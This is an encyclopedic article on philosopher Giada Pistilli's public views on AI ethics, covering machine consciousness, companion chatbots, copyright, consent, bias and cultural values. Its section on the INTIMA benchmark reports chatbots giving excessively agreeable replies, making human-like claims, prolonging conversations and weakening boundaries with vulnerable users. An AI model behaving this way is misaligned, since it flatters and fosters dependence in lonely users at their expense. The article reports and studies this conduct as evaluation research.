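# Giada Pistilli's public statements on AI ethics in interviews, French media and talks

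## Who Giada Pistilli is and where she has spoken

Giada Pistilli is an Italian philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), especially conversational systems. For nearly four years she was Principal Ethicist at Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that runs the main website where developers openly share AI models. She now works in the science team of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds language models. Since 2022 she has commented on AI in newspapers, broadcasts, podcasts, conferences and a city hall hearing, in French, English and Italian. Her subjects range from talk of conscious machines to whether a local authority should let a chatbot answer its residents.

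Some terms come up constantly in Pistilli's statements. A large language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, and most now run on a large language model. An AI agent uses software tools to take several steps towards a goal with limited human direction. In 2025 Pistilli and three colleagues published a paper against building fully autonomous agents. Open-source AI is AI whose makers publish its components for others to use. Pistilli stresses that published code alone is of limited use, since a user also needs the training data and enough computing power.

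### From political science to Mistral

Pistilli came to AI through politics. According to the CV she published while at Hugging Face, she took a bachelor's degree in political science and international relations at Teramo, in Italy, and spent an Erasmus year at Sciences Po Rennes. In 2016 she was a trainee for six months with the European Parliament's subcommittee on human rights, where she drafted amendments and voting lists. In 2017 she began a master's in ethics and political philosophy at the Sorbonne, and wrote her dissertation on AI and participatory democracy.

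She gives a more personal version in Women in AI's *Interview with Giada Pistilli*, from her first year at Hugging Face. She credits the Sorbonne philosopher Michel Puech with teaching her applied ethics of technology when AI ethics hardly existed as a field. She describes herself as "first-generation" and from "a very humble family", and says that doing research on a precarious income was out of the question. So at the end of 2019 she took an industrial PhD contract, under which a company employs the doctoral student.

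Pistilli worked as a research engineer at Les Petits Bots, a Paris startup that made chatbots for French local governments, from October 2019 to May 2022. She led a team of developers and designers working on ethical recommendations for the chatbots' design and use. She has since spoken about an experiment with a citizen chatbot in an area of about 60,000 people around Dax, in south-west France. She therefore had more than two years' experience with public-service chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and most commentators took up the subject.

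Pistilli finished her doctorate in 2024. In her thesis, *For an ethics of conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Pistilli, 2024), she argues that philosophers should work alongside engineers instead of judging their products from outside. She also recommends using ethical frameworks to set a system's aims at the start, provided developers revise the frameworks as problems appear. Her boldest claim is that developers should prioritize narrow AI, designed for a specific task, over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could handle most intellectual work, because narrow systems are easier for people to oversee and for engineers to control. Her present employer, Mistral, develops general-purpose language models, so the thesis should not be read as a statement of the company's plans.

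Hugging Face hired Pistilli in May 2022. In *Ethics and AI*, a 2023 interview for the French telecoms group Orange, she called the company "a bit like GitHub for artificial intelligence", referring to the site where programmers store and share code. Developers use Hugging Face's platform to build, train and publish models, and to find datasets and finished applications. Its users range from students with private projects to Meta and Google. *Inside Hugging Face* (2023), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, described the company as much more relevant than OpenAI to the everyday life of a machine-learning developer.

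At Hugging Face, she did research, alone and with colleagues in linguistics, cognitive science and law. She also followed regulation and public policy, and led content moderation, deciding with the legal team what the platform would host. She gave Orange the example of someone who wants to clean up the comments on a website and needs to train a toxic language detector on insults. Somebody else could use the same material to make a bot that produces insults. In cases like this, she said, Hugging Face asked the developers to keep the model private. Few company philosophers have had a say in such decisions, and her remarks on moderation draw on this daily work.

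She belonged to Hugging Face's Machine Learning and Society team. The team grew out of BigScience, an open research project with more than a thousand participants that built the multilingual model BLOOM, and had produced over sixty papers, tools and other outputs by its third anniversary (Hugging Face, 2025). It chose its research questions from what it saw developers doing on the company's platform, so it could observe open AI systems more closely than the ones companies keep private.

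The date of Pistilli's move to Mistral is known only roughly. Her Hugging Face profile, *Giada Pistilli*, still listed her as Principal Ethicist in early November 2025. She says she spent "nearly four years" at the company, which, counting from May 2022, suggests she left in the first months of 2026. Some of her author pages are out of date. For instance, Tech Policy Press' *Giada Pistilli* still lists her old post.

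Mistral AI says Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023. It publishes open-source language models and sells related services, including a cloud platform. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026) put its valuation at 11.7 billion euros after a funding round in September 2025. Pistilli describes her work there as model behaviour and "cultural and multilingual alignment", meaning how well a model's behaviour fits the values of people across cultures and languages. Mistral AI's job advertisement *Model Behavior Architect* suggests what model behaviour work involves at the company, though it may not match her own post. It asks for people who can write policies for a model, measure how the model behaves, and agree with the science team on what "good" looks like in a given area.

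AI laboratories increasingly look for training in philosophy like Pistilli's, according to Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, which draws on an article in *The Economist*. At Hugging Face, she examined and helped police models that mostly came from elsewhere, but at Mistral she works among the people who make the models.

### What she has said, and in what form

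Her signed articles are the best evidence of what she thinks, because she chose the subjects and is responsible for the wording. She has written three for Tech Policy Press, an American outlet on technology and democracy. In one, she argues that debates about AI consciousness distract from more urgent matters. In another, she applies Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance (a society that tolerates everything will end up at the mercy of the intolerant) to content moderation. In the third, she asks what AI companies could learn from the mistakes of social media. She also wrote in Italian for *Wired Italia* about ChatGPT and loneliness, and published essays on the blog of Hugging Face, her employer at the time. She wrote most of her academic papers with others, sometimes dozens of them, so readers can't safely attribute a given sentence in those papers to her.

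Pistilli's posts on the social network Bluesky are short and often joking. In 2025 she wrote that other people fall in love with their chatbots, while she was "mistreating Claude when my code breaks" (Claude is Anthropic's chatbot). The posts are useful mainly for dates and for her summaries of what she has said elsewhere.

Question-and-answer interviews, such as those with Orange and Women in AI, print her answers at some length, but the interviewer chooses the questions and someone prepares the text afterwards, sometimes carelessly. In the Women in AI interview, she says that much of the investment in AI ethics consists of lobbyists, "industries hiding behind a veneer of ethical reflection" and "pure ethics washing". The published text then numbers her next remark, that there are always positives and negatives, as another item on that list, which is a harmless mistake. Her criticism is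 striking for a company ethicist, though she softened it by saying that industry is "(usually)" willing to look into ethical problems.

Pistilli's podcast interviews include second thoughts that an editor would cut from a printed interview, but her wording in them may be looser than in anything she would sign. *The Good Robot*, hosted by Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, covers gender, feminism and technology. AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) announced her episode on 14 November. According to The Good Robot's *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli*, she discussed what it means for an AI company to take ethics seriously, the state of feminism in France, and value pluralism, which in AI means building systems around the values of different groups of people. In early 2025 she recorded an episode of *Crash Talk* in Italian about synthetic data, open source,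 conversational agents and the environmental cost of AI.

Much of Pistilli's public visibility comes from television and radio, but these appearances provide little usable record of her views. She lists appearances on BFMTV, TF1, France 24 and the Italian broadcaster RAI, as well as programmes for the radio station France Culture, but the list doesn't include what she argued. Slightly more is available for one broadcast. After a segment on the history of AI for the France 5 programme *En société*, in early 2025, she wrote that one basic question had emerged from it: if AI can outdo humans at certain tasks, what is our added value? This is her account of the segment, not a transcript.

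She has also given many talks, including a TEDx talk in Verona in May 2023, "Generative AI: Is Ethical Development Possible?", and lectures at Amsterdam, York and Oxford. The surviving record is usually an abstract. pretalx's *Giada Pistilli* lists her hour-long session on 16 August 2023 at EuroSciPy, a conference for scientists who program in Python, on how to get from philosophical foundations to practical implementation. She gave a keynote near Paris that November, and in her abstract, *Conversational AI Ethics*, she promised case studies from BigScience. Speakers write abstracts weeks ahead, so these show what she planned to cover. They also show that in 2023 she kept returning to how ethics works in practice.

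The fullest French document is the City of Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), the record of a hearing at Paris City Hall on 24 April 2024. The hearing was the eighth in a series and dealt with AI and ethics. Pénélope Komitès, the deputy mayor for innovation, led it, and staff from three political groups and members of a citizens' council attended. Pistilli shared the session with Éric Salobir, president of the Human Technology Foundation. The city was considering an ethics committee and a charter for its own use of AI, so the questions were practical and her listeners might act on the answers. She explained at length what Hugging Face does, why she distrusts the word "bias", and what had gone wrong with chatbots for citizens.

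The record is a poor source for her exact words, though. It prints BigScience as "Big Sense" and describes the project as coming out of the BLOOM model, when the model came out of the project. A footnote to her remarks on BLOOM's ethical charter leads to the charter of the Bloom Association, a French ocean conservation charity. It also has her dating ethics to the middle of the twentieth century. She presumably meant *applied* ethics, since she is a philosopher with a Sorbonne doctorate and goes on to discuss bioethics committees. The editors also seem to have changed the spoken French *on*, which often means people in general, to *nous*, "we", nearly everywhere, so it is sometimes hard to tell whether she is speaking for her company or for humanity. Her arguments still come through, because she supports most of them with examples too specific for an editor to have invented.

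News articles are the most widely read source for Pistilli's statements, but also the least detailed. A journalist may interview an expert for half an hour and print only the two sentences that suit the story. Pistilli lists *Nature*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Figaro* and *La Repubblica* among the publications that have featured her work. She has sometimes given her own summary of what she told a journalist, which is a useful check on what the newspaper chose to print. In spring 2025, she reported telling *The Washington Post* that hostile actors were "grooming" language models with disinformation, and that models become easier to manipulate the more they draw on real-time information.

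Nearly all of this material dates from Pistilli's years at Hugging Face, which had a stake in the subject. She told the City of Paris that Hugging Face tries to be as "agnostic" as possible between AI developers, because it makes no finished products and the platform itself is the product. That fairly describes its position between Meta and Google, but it doesn't make the company neutral between open and closed AI, since a platform for sharing models gains when more developers share them. Her reservations about openness don't show that her views were independent of the company's, because when she told the hearing that not everything can be open to everyone, she presented this as the company's own approach.

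Some of her concerns predate the job, however. In March 2021, while still at the startup, she gave a Sorbonne seminar on the ethics of a citizen chatbot. That November, six months before Hugging Face hired her, she spoke at a Sydney conference on the American values built into language models.

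## Conscious machines and attachment to chatbots

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. LaMDA was a family of language models, the largest with 137 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Google had trained it on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue. Lemoine published a long conversation with LaMDA, and Ivakhiv (2022) quotes one of its lines in *Sentience, LaMDA-style*: "Sometimes I experience new feelings that I cannot explain perfectly in your language." Google put Lemoine on leave for going public with trade secrets. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told *The Washington Post*, in an interview quoted by The Wire Science, and he added that it made no difference whether the person had a brain or a billion lines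 of code.

Pistilli (2022) replied within days in *Debating Whether AI is Conscious Is A Distraction from Real Problems*. She was already irritated, and a couple of weeks earlier, after yet another audience asked her about conscious machines, she had complained in a Twitter thread that went viral.

### The argument from illusion

Pistilli starts from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Turing proposed an "imitation game", which a machine wins by convincing a human questioner that it is human. She thinks this tests illusion more than intelligence, and that chatbot developers want to create the same illusion. She writes that speaking in the first person is one of a chatbot's main tasks, and that making users believe they are talking to a person is part of the experience, as the engineers know perfectly well.

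Lemoine's reaction reminded Pistilli of how small children often grow attached to a blanket or a toy. Psychologists call this a transitional object because the child transfers to it some of its feelings for its parents. If people project feelings onto objects so readily, a strong impression of meeting a mind is poor evidence that a mind is there. She thinks experts who know this should explain it to the public and stop feeding "fear, angst, and false myths". AI systems already in use raise questions of ethics and social justice that she considers urgent, and the debate about consciousness draws attention away from them.

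She was harsher that month in *Wired*. In *LaMDA and the Sentient AI Trap*, Johnson (2022) quoted her as saying that the prevailing story about AI was "mainly based on lies to sell products and take advantage of the hype". Johnson also paraphrased her view that speculation about sentience makes people readier to base claims on subjective impressions instead of scientific proof. Her charge of lying may fit the industry's marketing in general, but it doesn't fit this case, since Google suspended the man who claimed LaMDA was sentient.

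The argument succeeds against Lemoine's evidence. People often talk about their feelings and souls, so a model that learns to continue human dialogue will produce sentences about them whether or not it has any experience, and no one can tell from those sentences whether it does. The comparison with the blanket is weaker. A blanket doesn't answer, and a child who clings to one rarely concludes that it is conscious. Lemoine drew his conclusion from the content of LaMDA's replies, so the comparison explains attachment better than it explains his belief.

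The argument can't show that LaMDA had no experiences, or that no machine could have them, just as discrediting a witness doesn't prove the opposite of the testimony. Pistilli stays within this limit in her last line, where she writes only that humans are the one kind of conscious companion "we can be certain" about, but she goes beyond it when she calls large language models "merely tools made so well that they manage to delude us".

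Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examined arguments of this kind, which try to remove a reason for believing in machine minds. One common version relies on the odd failures of language models. If a model solves a problem and then fails on a very similar one, perhaps it never understood the first. But people have predictable failures too. *Deflating Deflationism* uses the old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon, seeing the injured son, says "that boy is my son". Many people are stumped because they assume that a surgeon is a man, yet nobody infers that they can't think. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise argue that calling language models "just next-token predictors" needs more justification than it usually gets, because the models are arguably the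 best available predictors of human cognition. Both papers are mainly about thinking, and a system might think in some sense without feeling anything, so neither supports Lemoine's claim of sentience.

There is nevertheless a case for studying AI welfare now, meaning whether AI systems have interests that people ought to take into account. Companies can run enormous numbers of copies of a model, so if such systems could suffer, a mistake would be repeated across all of them. Companies also make decisions about design and training long before anyone settles the science. The opposite mistake would do harm too, if people gave up real benefits to protect systems that feel nothing. Pistilli's own argument strengthens the case, because if a model's words about itself are worthless as evidence, researchers need another kind, and they won't have it ready unless they start early. In the op-ed she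 writes that the interests of the humans involved are critical, "not the machines". That is a reasonable priority for 2022, but as a principle it assumes an answer to the question she wanted to set aside.

### Whether the debate is a distraction

Pistilli argued that the question of machine consciousness, even if legitimate, takes up too much attention, citing her experience of question-and-answer sessions, where it came up nearly every time. Other critics have made the same complaint about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity. *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies to that piece.

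In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that second complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

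As one would expect, the catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't fall. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Across all the groups in the third study, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

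One result does favour the distraction claim. In the second study, the catastrophic headlines lowered the impact people expected from present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

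These experiments are only indirect evidence against Pistilli's claim, because they dealt with extinction rather than consciousness and measured people's worries just after they had read a few headlines. Her complaint was about time and expertise, which are limited. An audience that spends twenty minutes asking about sentience has twenty minutes less to ask about bias, however worried it remains about both. Her claim is therefore plausible for a conference. It remains unproven that such debates lead journalists, funders and legislators to neglect present harms, and surveys of this kind can't settle the question.

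### Competition with machines

The op-ed's claim that machines don't compete with humans has held up least well. Pistilli wanted experts to tell the public that superintelligent machines aren't replacing humans and that "they are not even competing with us". By the end of 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and finishing ahead of people in forecasting contests. A forecaster faces competition from a machine that does the work better, even if the machine has no intention of competing. Pistilli could answer that she meant intention, since the op-ed also denies that anyone wants to take humanity's "throne". Her claim was a fair description of the chatbots of 2022, but too strong as a general reassurance.

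By early 2025 she was framing the matter differently. After the France 5 programme she asked what people still add if AI outdoes them at certain tasks, accepting a comparison between people and AI that the op-ed had dismissed. In February 2025 she also took part in a France Culture programme on the passage from weak to strong AI, with the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and the engineer and author Axel Cypel. Sorbonne University's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025) lists questions put to the guests, including whether strong AI is scientifically plausible and whether the fears about it are justified, but not their answers, so it doesn't show what Pistilli argued. The notice uses "strong AI" for a system that surpasses the human brain's performance, while many philosophers, following John Searle, use it for a machine that has a mind. A system could meet the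 first definition without meeting the second, and the term's two meanings are one reason why discussions of superintelligence and of consciousness are so easily confused.

The best evidence that her position shifted is *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, a paper she wrote with the cognitive scientist Stefano Palminteri. Inflationary claims treat language models as a big step towards general intelligence or even consciousness, while deflationary claims dismiss them as "mere trickster artifacts" without real cognitive abilities. Palminteri and Pistilli suggest that both extremes may stem partly from wishful thinking, cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs, which people relieve by adjusting one) and the illusion of understanding something more deeply than one does. They recommend a "skeptical open mind", which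 means investigating the models' cognitive abilities while staying cautious about grand claims.

By comparison, the 2022 line about tools that "manage to delude us" looks very much like the deflationary extreme. So her position became more balanced, at least on cognition. On consciousness it changed less, since the paper still urges caution about exaggerated claims, and the op-ed had already allowed that comparing human and artificial brains was interesting. The paper's middle position may also owe something to her co-author.

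On Bluesky, Pistilli wrote that whichever side readers take, their position "likely stems from psychological biases". This is a stronger claim than the one in the paper's abstract, where biases only "may" shape the extremes. The diagnosis also has a weakness, because knowing why somebody holds a view doesn't settle whether it is true. People who prefer the middle have motives too, such as wanting to look sensible.

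### Intimacy and advertising

The op-ed presented the illusion that a machine is a person mostly as a mistake for experts to correct. Pistilli's writing on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, adds that companies can exploit this illusion. She wrote on Bluesky that some assistants feel like companions and others like tools, and that the difference is sometimes "just clever design" rather than better technology.

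Two co-written articles from autumn 2025 address the commercial side of attachment to chatbots. Hugging Face's *Advertisement, Privacy, and Intimacy* notes that many people became warier of what they posted after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, yet they now tell chatbots about their health, debts, relationships and sexual preferences. The article attributes this to the form of the exchange, since a chat has no visible audience and resembles a session with a counsellor. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, adds that a search engine answers separate questions, whereas an assistant increasingly draws on earlier conversations.

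At a University of Sydney event in 2023, Pistilli had warned about advertising in chatbots, and the article repeats her reasons. Sponsored content could displace the information a user most needs. Users also might not recognise an advertisement inside an answer that sounds like neutral advice, whereas they can recognise a banner ad.

Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a computer scientist who was her colleague at Hugging Face, write in *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let's Learn from Social Media Mistakes* (Kaffee and Pistilli, 2025) that AI assistants "compete for intimacy", whereas older advertising competed for attention. An assistant that knows someone's late-night worries could steer them towards a product or a political opinion while appearing to help. They think the law is unprepared in both the European Union and the United States. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities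 or materially distort their behaviour, and the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered chatbot providers to explain how they monitor harm, but manipulation is harder to spot in a private conversation than on a web page.

Kaffee and Pistilli wrote their article in response to a report that Meta would use people's conversations with its AI to target advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta told Fortune (2025) that ads would not appear inside the conversations. The news therefore confirmed their worry about data, but their stronger warning, about persuasion within the chatbot's answers, was still a prediction in Meta's case. The first problem calls for limits on data use, and the second for clear labels or a ban on paid influence over answers. Kaffee and Pistilli put much of their hope in open models that people can run on their own machines. This would keep what people confide away from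 advertisers, but a lonely user could become just as attached to a chatbot run this way.

### Measuring how chatbots respond

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test messages, for measuring how often ordinary chatbots encourage attachment. The researchers chose 53 detailed personal accounts from 698 posts containing the word "companion" on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used these to list behaviours such as naming the chatbot, using it in place of therapy or preferring it to people. Three language models then each wrote four messages per behaviour, of the kind a user might send. The researchers dropped four poor ones, leaving 368 messages covering 31 behaviours.

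The researchers sent every message once to Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet. A fifth model, Qwen-3, rated each of the 1,472 replies low, medium or high on eight traits. Four traits reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the conversation, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for instance by referring the user to a friend or a professional, or refusing a human role.

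All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. Both are open models, so openness alone apparently doesn't determine how much a model encourages companionship. When a user felt that only the chatbot understood them, Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)", while Phi-4 mentioned professional counsellors. The most worrying companionship trait, presenting the AI as superior to human company, was also the rarest.

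The commercial models set boundaries on different topics. When messages were about love and friendship, Claude was the most likely of the four models to refuse a human role. When they were about grief, loneliness or mental health, it set boundaries least often, at about the same rate as Gemma-3, while o3-mini set them more often. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken "precisely when user vulnerability increases", and call this the most concerning pattern. This describes Claude better than o3-mini. There is stronger evidence that all the models explained their technical limits when a user described them as "growing" or "learning". So they could set boundaries, but didn't do so consistently when a user was becoming dependent.

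The benchmark is limited because it tests single replies, while attachment grows over weeks. It also relied on one AI judge, and the paper presents the scores as charts, with no check against human ratings. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the eight traits and two further measures with three AI judges, which gave three different ratings in only about 1.57% of cases. This is mildly reassuring about consistency, but the three models could still make the same mistake.

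INTIMA also raises again the question of machine consciousness, which Pistilli called a distraction. It counts a model's reference to its lack of consciousness as a healthy boundary, as when Phi-4 told a user that it had no feelings. Such a denial is probably the right output for protecting a lonely user. But it is a product of training, as was LaMDA's claim to be conscious, and is no better as evidence about machine minds.

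### What companions do for their users

Benchmarks of chatbot replies can't measure whether users end up better or worse off, and some users clearly benefit. Stefano Puntoni of the Wharton School told Knowledge at Wharton about a study in which companion chatbots eased people's loneliness, at least briefly.

When Garofalo and Vecchione asked people when they turned to chatbots for support (*All the Lonely People*, 2025), they kept hearing "When I'm alone." People meant late at night, before a date or during insomnia, and the chatbot helped some of them get through those times. This resembles Pistilli's example of the blanket that comforts a child who is alone and needs to feel protected. She used the comparison to explain an error, but psychologists generally regard such objects as a normal part of growing up, and a source of comfort can be useful without being conscious.

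OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied about 1,000 ChatGPT users, and the most intensive users felt lonelier and more attached to the chatbot, according to Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*. *On Crisis Reports Mini-series #3* (2025), a podcast episode that appears to discuss the same four-week study, mentions both short-term comfort and a risk of dependence. Heavy use could cause loneliness, but it could also result from it, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

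This makes it hard to say how firmly a chatbot should discourage attachment. INTIMA gives credit for referring people to a professional, but someone who confides in a chatbot late at night and gets a referral may feel dismissed. Pistilli acknowledged the difficulty in a post on her Hugging Face profile, writing that safeguards in conversational systems "can sometimes feel more paternalistic than supportive".

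## Training data, bias and cultural values

The choice of training data, like the design of a chatbot's safeguards, reflects somebody's idea of what is good for users. In her 2023 interview with Orange, Pistilli said that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) had entered a "Wild West era". She saw a risk that developers, who were training huge models on vast amounts of data, would put quantity before quality. Her idea of quality was partly legal, since she said Hugging Face's scientists were looking for "duly authorized" data that people could lawfully use and share.

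Pistilli said that a company building an image generator should ask about copyright and about the consent of the people in the photographs. Researchers had found pornography in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and she warned that even well-meaning users could end up producing soft porn. The copyright problem is harder to see in text, because a writer's style is less recognisable than an artist's, but language models may also have learned from protected books and newspapers. She also wanted varied data, because a model trained on only one set of arguments will keep repeating it. But catalogues that are ready to license tend to belong to large publishers and picture agencies, so a developer who uses only authorised material may end up with less varied data.

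### The Getty case

Pistilli told Orange that Getty Images' lawsuit against Stable Diffusion's developer, Stability AI, would "create a major legal precedent". It hasn't yet done so in England. Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reported, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025, finding that the model doesn't store the pictures it learned from. When the judge later gave Getty permission to appeal, she had wording added to the order clarifying that the court had never ruled on training, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026 but, judging by the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*,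 it will leave some of those questions open.

Courts elsewhere have gone further. A US appeals court rejected an AI company's claim that copying protected works for training was fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026). That case concerned a legal search tool, so it may not settle the matter for image generators. A Munich court found that the music generator Suno had infringed copyright both by training on songs and by memorising them. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song imperfectly, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Their ruling contradicts the High Court's on whether a model contains copies. Pistilli was right that the courts would have to decide, but the precedents have come from other cases and they disagree.

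In June 2026, Getty announced an agreement to license its images to OpenAI for display. In *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, Gould (2026) points out that the deal raises the question of whether artists are treated fairly. Such agreements can settle what an agency is owed, but the people in the photographs are usually not parties to them.

### Consent

The Orange interview only touched on those people's consent. Pistilli and Trevelin devoted a book chapter to it, *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025). They note that consent in data protection may differ from permission in copyright. For a photograph, the photographer permits the use of the work, and the person photographed consents to the use of information about them. European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time.

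People's data is often collected without their consent. Clearview AI, for example, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites for its facial recognition tool without informing the people in them. Even people who are asked for consent can't foresee how their data will be used. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the scope problem. They give the example of a voice actor who makes recordings for a text-to-speech system so that it can narrate audiobooks. The same system could be used to make her voice endorse a politician or give financial advice.

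Withdrawing consent is difficult too. Once a model has been trained on a person's data, developers can't cleanly remove that person's influence without retraining it, and some of the model's output may already be in the next model's training data. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap" in which people freely hand over data that enable predictions that later narrow their choices, for instance when they apply for a loan. They conclude that a "consent gap" exists between what people agree to and what their data make possible.

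The argument about withdrawal is the most convincing. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods, including one that splits the training data so that developers need to retrain only the affected part. But these methods are costly for large models and can't withdraw what a model has already produced. Creative workers made a related point in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025). Almost all of them thought AI couldn't yet replace them, but many were concerned about how it might advance, and consent given only at the start could harm them later.

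The scope problem is a weaker objection to consent. Nobody who publishes a book or poses for a photograph can foresee every use of it, and few people would conclude that their consent was void. An actor's contract with a developer can allow audiobooks and forbid political advertising. If the developer breaks it, the actor's consent is still valid, but the actor needs a way to enforce its limits. Pistilli and Trevelin accept something like this in their proposals. They would shift the burden from individuals to developers and regulators through privacy-preserving defaults and a duty on companies to demonstrate that they comply. Their example of consent done well is Apple's permissions for health data, which let users choose what to share, with whom and for what purpose. That example doesn't involve a generative model, which tends to support their diagnosis.

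### Bias and points of view

At the 2024 City of Paris hearing, Pistilli said she didn't much like the word "bias". Philosophically, she said, everyone is biased, since we always ask a question from a particular point of view. She was sceptical of people who promise to "debias" AI, because content that stops promoting one point of view will favour another.

Her example was Google's Gemini model, whose developers had tried to allow for diversity. According to the record, she said that it showed samurai as Second World War soldiers, which garbles the episode. In February 2024, people who asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong.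 Pistilli concluded that good intentions matter less in ethics than the result.

The episode supports that lesson, but it is a poor example of her argument about bias. The pictures misrepresented the German army of 1943 whatever one thinks of diversity, and Google could correct them without adopting another contestable view. A request for a picture of "a surgeon" has no neutral answer, because the model must either reflect the profession as it is or show it as it might become. Pistilli had raised this question on The Good Robot the year before, asking whether a model should represent society as it is today, with all its problems, or the society we would like in five or ten years.

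Engineers can measure and reduce much of what they call bias. If a speech recognition system makes twice as many mistakes with Senegalese French as with Parisian French, its developers can collect more recordings and check whether the gap closes. Doing so doesn't put anyone's point of view at a disadvantage. Pistilli's argument applies again when developers choose what to measure. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay their loans at different rates. A scoring system generally can't make the same errors equally often in both groups and also have a given score mean the same risk in both, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

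Developers can make some progress even with openly political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, described a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted. So readers don't always see a correction as replacing one slant with another. But this was neutrality between two American parties, and readers in France or Turkey might place the political center elsewhere.

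### Value pluralism and English

Pistilli thinks no neutral viewpoint is available, so she favours value pluralism, the view that there are several legitimate values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. On The Good Robot, she described it as respecting different sets of values and acknowledging that none is superior, or simply right or wrong. She said this focus was one reason she and Hugging Face had liked each other.

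Pistilli connects pluralism with language. When the podcast conversation turned to France's dispute over gender-inclusive French, she rejected the idea that language carries no values. She praised Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, and groups protecting the Māori language. At the Paris hearing, she said that she was studying the omnipresence of English in AI and trying to fight it, but that work on other languages was still marginal.

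Adding languages doesn't necessarily add points of view. In 2023 Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein put survey questions to multilingual models in different languages. The answers varied with the language, but they didn't necessarily match how people in those countries had answered the surveys. A model may write fluent Turkish and still express opinions that few people in Turkey hold. English is also the language of Singapore and Australia, so its dominance is an imperfect measure of American influence.

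### Testing models for values

Pistilli's own evidence begins with *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, which she published in 2022 with Rebecca Johnson and five others. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to summarise value-laden texts in different languages, and checked whether the values in the summaries conflicted with those in the texts. In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) describe the result as "a consistent US-centric perspective" and call the 2022 study exploratory. It showed that a model could replace a text's values with American ones, but couldn't show how often this happened.

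CIVICS was meant to add quantitative evidence. It is a collection of 699 statements in German, French, English, Italian and Turkish about immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. The researchers gathered them by hand, without machine translation, from governments, news agencies, campaign groups and other organizations in eight countries. They then asked five chat models whether each statement was true. If a statement wasn't in English, they tested both the original and an English translation. The models were Qwen 1.5 from China, Mistral 7B from France, and Llama 3, Gemma and Command-R, which the paper lists as American. Command-R also graded all the answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and marked refusals.

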